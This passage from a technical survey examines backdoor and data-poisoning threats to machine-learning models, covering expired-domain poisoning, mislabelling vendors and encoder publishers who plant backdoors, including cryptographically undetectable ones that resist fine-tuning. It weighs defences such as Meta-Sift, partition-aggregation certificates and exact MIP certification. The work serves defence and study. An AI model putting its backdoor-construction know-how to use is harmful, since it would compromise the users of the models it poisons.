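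A defender may assume that this attacker can poison only a small percentage of the dataset, but not that the number of poisoned examples is small. Even 0.01% of LAION-400M is tens of thousands of images, and Carlini and Terzis needed only a few hundred for their backdoor. A defence can therefore rely on the price of domains to keep the poisoning rate low, but not to keep the number of poisoned images down to a few hundred.

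Hashes stop this attacker if the maintainers published them before the attacker bought the domains, and the images that pass the check can then serve as a clean set. If a dataset has no hashes, the developer could discard images from domains that have since changed owners, or else use detectors that examine the content. The developer runs the training, so the defender can assume the attacker has not tampered with it.

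### A contributor of labelled data

A contributor who supplies both images and labels can mislabel the images. Hashes don't help, because the data was already poisoned when the developer received it. The developer knows how many examples the contributor supplied, which puts an upper limit on how many are poisoned, but if the whole dataset came from a single vendor, every example could be.

Many defences also need a small set of clean examples. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested what happens to five of them when a little poison gets into that set:

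| Defence | What the figures measure | Clean set | Poisoned images in a set of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poison found | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.1% |
| MNTD | Poisoned models ranked above clean ones | 99.9% | 10 in 1,000 | 62.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | ASR after repair | 18.8% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.7% |
| I-BAU | ASR after repair | 12.6% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.8% |
| MW-Net | Accuracy despite wrong labels | 91.2% | 20 in 100 | 81.8% |

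One poisoned image made the frequency detector useless.

Asking people to pick out clean images works only against some kinds of poison. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 experts from data-labelling companies and gave each of them 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them poisoned. The experts missed about 10% of the poisoned images when the labels were false, but more than 86% when only the images had been changed, hardly better than the 90% expected from guessing. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so people might do better with larger ones.

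Whether a random sample would do depends on the poisoning rate. If a fraction $p$ of the dataset is poisoned, a random sample of $m$ examples is entirely clean with probability

$$(1-p)^m$$

A random sample of 100 images has a 0.6% chance of containing no poisoned images at a poisoning rate of 5%, a 37% chance at 1% and a 99% chance at 0.01%. For a defender who needs a small clean set, contributors who supply much of a dataset are therefore a greater problem than attackers who reach a tiny part of the web. Large clean sets are harder to obtain, even at low poisoning rates. At a rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 100,000 pairs, the number CleanCLIP used in its main tests, would contain about ten poisoned pairs.

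Zeng and colleagues' method, Meta-Sift, looks for the clean examples itself. It tries to divide the dataset so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. If the poison differs from the clean data, a model trained on clean examples should do badly on it, so the best division should put most of the poison in the part the model wasn't trained on. Running the search several times on randomly altered images makes the choice more reliable. In tests with 12 kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images it chose never included a poisoned one.

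Meta-Sift assumes that most of the data is clean, which a single vendor could prevent, and that the poison is hard to predict from clean examples. Ordinary photographs of birds with a trigger and the label "bird" might pass, because a model trained on clean data would recognise the birds. But Turner and colleagues found that this kind of poison works poorly unless the attacker makes the birds harder to recognise, which should also raise that model's loss. A contributor may therefore have to choose between poison that works and poison that Meta-Sift misses. Still, on a dataset of traffic signs, Meta-Sift was worse at selecting large clean sets when the attacker had changed only the images.

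### A publisher of encoders

Assuming that labels are correct or that few examples are poisoned does not help a defender against the publisher of a trained encoder, who could have planted a backdoor without poisoning any data. A hash of the file shows only that the user has the version the publisher released. The user may have clean data for their own task and can train the downstream classifier honestly, but neither shows that the encoder has no backdoor.

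Goldwasser and colleagues show how strong such an attacker can be. Their simplest construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a component to the model that checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature of another part and, if it is, overrides the model's answer. A tester without the key can't feasibly find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, but someone who inspects the parameters might notice the added component.

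Their second construction also withstands inspection. It applies to a network with a single hidden layer, which computes

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\left(2\pi\left(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i\right)\right)\right)$$

An honest trainer draws each vector $g_i$ and offset $b_i$ at random and then learns the weights $w_i$. The attacker instead draws the $g_i$ and $b_i$ from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which flips the sign of their weighted sum and so reverses the answer. Distinguishing these vectors and offsets from truly random ones is at least as hard as solving the problems that some modern encryption relies on.

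Two weaknesses limit this backdoor's usefulness to the attacker. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work at least as well.

The user cannot rely on fine-tuning either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it, whatever the loss. A user who tried to fine-tune such a network would presumably notice that it was not learning, though.

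None of these proofs directly covers the encoders that people usually download. Bogdanov and colleagues' construction needs a fixed random first layer and strict limits on how much the later layers stretch or shrink distances. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that is closer to practice because it works on ordinary image classifiers. The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was between 93.5% and 99.6%, and three detectors did little better than guessing across three datasets. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in only some cases.

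That attack changes only the classifier's final layers, so a user who kept the encoder and trained a new classifier would discard the backdoor. The proof also has a weak point, which *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) criticises. Choudhary and colleagues add random noise to the parameters and prove that nobody can efficiently tell the backdoored model from an equally noisy clean one, but they do not prove that the backdoored model looks like the original. They argue that a fair detector should accept a noisy model that works correctly, but a cautious user could reject any model with unexplained noise.

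Some defences try to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. One, which Goldwasser and colleagues analysed in 2022, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. It works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, so the defender has to assume a limit on that change. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods that can provably weaken or remove some backdoors without access to the parameters. These methods rely on regularities in the true labels, which the publisher does not control.

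| Assumption | Owner of expired image domains | Contributor of labelled data | Publisher of encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labels | The attacker can't edit captions, but can make them false by changing pictures | No, unless someone else does the labelling | Holds only for the user's own task |
| Few poisoned examples | A small share, but possibly many images | At most what the contributor supplied | No limit |
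| Trusted clean set | Images that match early hashes | Needs another source or a method like Meta-Sift | The user's own data |
| Unchanged dataset or file | Yes, if hashes predate the purchase | Yes, but the poison is already inside | Shows only that the file is as published |
| Honest training | Yes | Yes | No |

### A guarantee based on a count

A defender can limit the damage each poisoned example does without having to recognise the poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into $k$ groups using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. It trains one classifier on each group and combines their predictions by vote. An added example goes into only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

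Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. A changed vote can cost the winner one vote and give a rival one, which narrows the gap by two. The answer therefore stays the same as long as the attacker adds or removes no more than

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}_{c' < c}\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

examples. The brackets mean rounding down, and $\mathbb{1}_{c' < c}$ is 1 if the rival class would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

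If 1,000 classifiers vote on a photograph, with 600 for "stop sign" and 300 for "speed limit", the gap is 300. The answer is therefore safe against 150 added examples, or 149 if "speed limit" would win a tie. That is fewer than the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in language models. A certificate for 250 would require a gap of about 500, such as 700 votes to 200. It would also require at least 500 classifiers, because the certificate can never exceed $k/2$ for $k$ classifiers. An altered example counts twice, as one removal and one addition, so a certificate for 150 additions covers only 75 altered images.

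An attack larger than the certificate covers may still fail, because the certificate assumes that every poisoned example reaches a different classifier and changes its vote in the worst possible way.

Levine and Feizi report the attack size up to which the method still classifies half of the test images correctly with a guarantee:

| Dataset | Classifiers | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Additions or removals |
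|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

More classifiers can produce larger gaps, but each one then learns from less data. On CIFAR-10 the loss of accuracy soon outweighs the gain. Khaddaj and colleagues explain that this is hard to avoid because the method works well only if the features that matter occur in many examples, and real datasets contain many useful features that are rare.

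Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the method on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, reduced to 64 pixels in width. They used 3 to 16 classifiers, so even a unanimous vote could guarantee an answer against at most eight added images. They also made the classifiers smaller, so training them took less time than training a single large model, but predictions with 16 classifiers could take about eight times as long.

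The developer can check the guarantee using only the possibly poisoned dataset. If the gap in the vote on that data is large enough, training on the clean dataset would have given the same answer. For a backdoor, the guarantee applies to the triggered input, so, as Wang and Feizi note, it helps only if the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. A trigger such as a tennis ball might fool even that model.

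Levine and Feizi's version for attackers who can change only labels has much larger certificates. On CIFAR-10 it tolerates 392 false labels at an accuracy of 89%. It trains one encoder with SimCLR on all the images, ignoring the labels, and divides only the labels among the classifiers. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who can change images, such as the owner of expired domains, because they could put a contrastive backdoor in the shared encoder and influence every vote at once.

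A defender should also be able to certify against dishonest contributors instead of individual examples. If each example carries its contributor's name and the rule puts all of a contributor's examples in the same group, each contributor can change only one vote, however many examples they supply. The guarantee would weaken if one attacker could pose as many contributors, and accuracy might fall if contributors supply very different kinds of data.

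*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each example in several classifiers. There may be little room for further progress. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee when they use the learning algorithm that needs the least data.

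### Exact certificates for very small models

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) calculates the worst possible attack instead of limiting its effect through votes. It combines the attacker's options, every training update and the final test into one large optimisation problem, in which some variables are yes-or-no choices, such as whether the attacker changes a particular example. If a solver finds a solution and proves that none is better, the result is both the strongest attack and an exact guarantee.

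The method requires no change to how the model is trained, but the guarantee holds only for one random seed, with the starting parameters and order of examples fixed. The attacker may know all of this and the training data, but can alter or replace only a set number of examples. Each poisoned example takes the original's place in the training order, so the guarantee does not cover added examples.

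So far the method works only on a very small scale. Sosnin and colleagues tested models with a single linear layer on datasets of 80, 100 and 320 training examples. On the dataset of 100 examples, the solver had an hour for each problem and could prove it had found the worst attack only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. For larger attacks it still gave a valid but inexact limit on the damage. Faster methods that only estimate such limits could not guarantee any correct answers in these tests.
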